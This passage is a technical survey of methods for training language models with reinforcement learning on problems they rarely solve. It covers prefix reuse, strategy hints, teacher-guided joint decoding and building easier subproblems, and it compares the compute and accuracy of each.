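The partial solution can also come from the model itself. Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, selected 1,000 problems that a version of Llama-3.1-8B had failed 512 times. They kept sampling until they had one correct answer to each, which takes an average of 1/p rollouts for a problem the model solves with probability p. They then cut each answer at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length, and trained the model on the original problems and the three partly solved versions of each.

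This method, PrefixRL, does the search once and reuses the result every time training returns to the problem. In ordinary training, a single success contributes to one update, and unless that update raises p substantially, the next success takes about as long to find.

With several starting points, the model can also learn a solution backwards. In the example with ten decisions, it can first practise the last few, then start earlier and practise the ones before them. Setlur and colleagues construct a theoretical case in which the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the length of the answer under ordinary training, but only polynomially when training from prefixes.

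On the original problems, PrefixRL reached the same training accuracy as the strongest alternative with about half the compute, including the initial search. The alternative first trained the model on the correct answers and then used ordinary reinforcement learning. With equal compute, PrefixRL's final accuracy was 45 percentage points higher for Llama and 30 points higher for a Qwen model. The ordinary runs used 8 to 64 rollouts per problem, so the saving compared with groups of 512 is unknown.

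The gain carried over to new problems without prefixes. On AIME 2025, PrefixRL's lead over the other methods grew from 18 points at k = 8 to 28 points at k = 64. Sharpening alone would tend to make the lead shrink as k rises.

The model did more than memorise the supplied steps. For one problem, about 90% of its initial answers to the partly solved versions used the Erdős–Gallai theorem, which many of the prefixes mentioned. During training, the model used that theorem less often and adopted an approach based on a theorem of Dirichlet, which had appeared in fewer than 2% of its initial answers. The same shift occurred on the original problem, although the model trained only on the partly solved versions.

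The source of the prefixes determines what such a result proves. In the main experiment, the base model had solved every problem on its own at least once, so PrefixRL shows that a model's own sampling, used more efficiently, can turn very rare answers into frequent ones. In another experiment, Setlur and colleagues gave Llama prefixes from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and these worked about as well. When help comes from another model or a person, success shows that the model can learn something its own sampling did not reach. That is a real gain in ability, but not evidence that larger groups or a different objective would have found the same solutions.

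Other models can often supply the missing solutions. *How LLMs Fail and Generalize in RTL Coding for Hardware Design?* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 models on 156 circuit-design problems, with ten attempts per problem. Another model solved most of the problems that one model failed in all ten attempts, and together the models solved 150. The paper calls a problem "unsolvable" for a model that fails it ten times, but ten attempts are too few to establish that.

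### Suggesting a strategy

A hint can be much smaller than a partial solution. In *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone*, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, suggests two strategies for each problem, such as "generating functions" or "Pythagorean theorem". It does not solve the problem, and nobody checks the suggestions. During training, about half the rollouts get one of the two hints, chosen at random, and the rest get none.

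A hint helps when the model rarely tries an approach, but only if the model can carry it out. Suppose a model uses generating functions in 1 of every 1,000 rollouts on a problem, succeeds in a fifth of the rollouts that use them, and never succeeds any other way. The first success takes 5,000 rollouts on average. If a hint makes the model use generating functions in half its rollouts, with the same success rate when it does, the average falls to 10.

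The NudgeRL method adds a second term to the training objective so that the model can use the skill without hints. For rollouts that the model wrote with a hint, this term raises the probability under the original prompt of those with positive advantages and lowers the probability of those with negative ones.

Of the methods in this section, NudgeRL has the most direct comparison with brute sampling. The table shows average pass@1 on five mathematics benchmarks, measured without hints. The token counts include the tokens used to write the hints.

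| Training | Rollouts per prompt | Average pass@1 | Million tokens | Compute (10¹⁸ operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 8 | 45.4% | 10.8 | 0.34 |
| GRPO | 32 | 48.7% | 44.7 | 1.42 |
| GRPO | 64 | 45.1% | 87.6 | 2.79 |
| NudgeRL | 8 | 48.9% | 9.0 | 0.49 |

NudgeRL matched the best GRPO run with a fifth of the tokens and about a third of the compute. But GRPO got worse when rollouts per prompt rose from 32 to 64. In the IsoCompute experiments, which adjusted the learning rate to the batch size, larger groups kept helping at high budgets, so a better-tuned GRPO run might narrow the gap.

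These benchmarks also contain many problems that the base model often solves, so the averages are weak evidence of how well a method finds a first correct solution to a problem. On the Apex Shortlist, by far the hardest of the five, NudgeRL scored 5.3% and GRPO with 32 rollouts 5.8%.

### Writing the answer jointly with a teacher

In *When All Rollouts Fail*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) object that prefixes train a model to continue from points it may never reach alone. In their method, PICO, the model in training (the student) starts from the original problem. A second model (the teacher), which alone sees an expert solution, restricts the student's choice of each token.

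At each step, the trainer keeps the tokens that rank highly with both models. It starts with the teacher's top token and extends the teacher's list until the shared tokens hold at least 80% of the student's probability. Suppose the student gives tokens A, B, C and D probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, and the teacher ranks B first and A second. B alone holds only 30%, but A and B together hold 80%, so the trainer excludes C and D, and the student samples A or B in proportion to its own probabilities. If the teacher's top 20 tokens don't hold enough of the student's probability, the student samples without this restriction.

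PICO uses this procedure only when all eight ordinary rollouts fail. It then generates one joint rollout, which replaces a failed one if its answer is correct. Joint rollouts succeeded for about 80% of such groups with a four-billion-parameter student and 76% with an eight-billion-parameter one. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, they succeeded for 36%.

The restriction keeps each token close to what the student would write, but small shifts add up over a long answer. Late in training, the shared tokens held about 94% of the student's probability on average. At that rate, a 1,000-token joint rollout is roughly 10²⁶ times as probable under joint decoding as under the student alone. The teacher can therefore move the student far from its usual answers. Because the teacher sees the solution and the verifier checks only the final answer, some rescued rollouts may reach the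 right answer through unsound steps.

The benefit remained when the student worked alone. Averaged across AIME 2025, AIME 2026 and HMMT 2026, the smaller student's pass@16 was 43.3%, compared with 34.5% after GRPO and 20.5% before training. The larger student's was 45.5%, compared with 34.7% after GRPO. However, another method, which only changed how training weights the tokens of successful rollouts, also reached 45.5% with the larger student.

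A training step took 43.6 minutes with PICO and 28.3 with GRPO, but the share of groups with a usable signal was 91.9% with PICO and 57.2% with GRPO. Both methods therefore produced about the same number of usable groups per minute, although PICO's included harder problems. Wang and colleagues kept the group size at eight, so they did not measure the effect of using the extra time for more ordinary rollouts.

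### Building easier problems from a hard one

Lu and colleagues use a hard problem's solution to create easier problems. They first tested whether these easier problems contain what the model is missing, using 98 problems that gpt-oss-120b had failed in every attempt. All the failed answers had ended normally, so the length limit did not cause the failures. A stronger model solved each problem, and the researchers used its solution to write one simpler subproblem that needed some of the same steps. After a language model had checked that the solved subproblem did not give away the original solution, they placed it in the prompt as an example.

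With the example, gpt-oss-120b solved 78 of the 98 problems at least once, and its average accuracy rose from 0% to 46.9%. Bad luck in the original attempts explains little of this gain, because new attempts without help solved only 9.5% of a larger set of about 1,250 problems with eight failures each.

But this result involved no training, so it shows that the model can use a missing step when given one, not that it has learned to find that step alone. To teach the missing skills, the full method breaks each hard problem into subproblems, writes harder variants of them and combines these variants into new problems. It keeps the new problems that the model solves in one to seven of eight attempts, so that the model can learn from them with ordinary GRPO.

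After this training, the model solved 25.0% of the 1,250 original problems at least once in eight attempts without an example in the prompt, and the share of correct rollouts rose from 1.7% to 8.5%. Some of the ability therefore carries over, though far less than the in-context result might suggest. The simpler method of asking a strong model for variations on the hard problems recovered nearly as many, 23.2%.

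Building the new problems took about 14.3 million tokens for a sample of 64 original problems, or 223,000 per original problem. That equals 14 rollouts of maximum length, but other models generated these tokens, at different prices. Lu and colleagues did not compare the method with spending the same amount on more rollouts.

Part of the improvement may come from fitting answers into the length limit. When answers were limited to 16,000 tokens, as in training, the model averaged 8.3 points more than its base on eight mathematics benchmarks. The lead was only 1.0 points at 24,000 tokens and 1.5 at 32,000. The recovery of the original problems was also measured at 16,000 tokens, so it may partly reflect shorter answers. On 47 especially hard competition problems, however, the lead stayed between 11 and 13 points at all three limits, which shorter answers alone would not easily explain.
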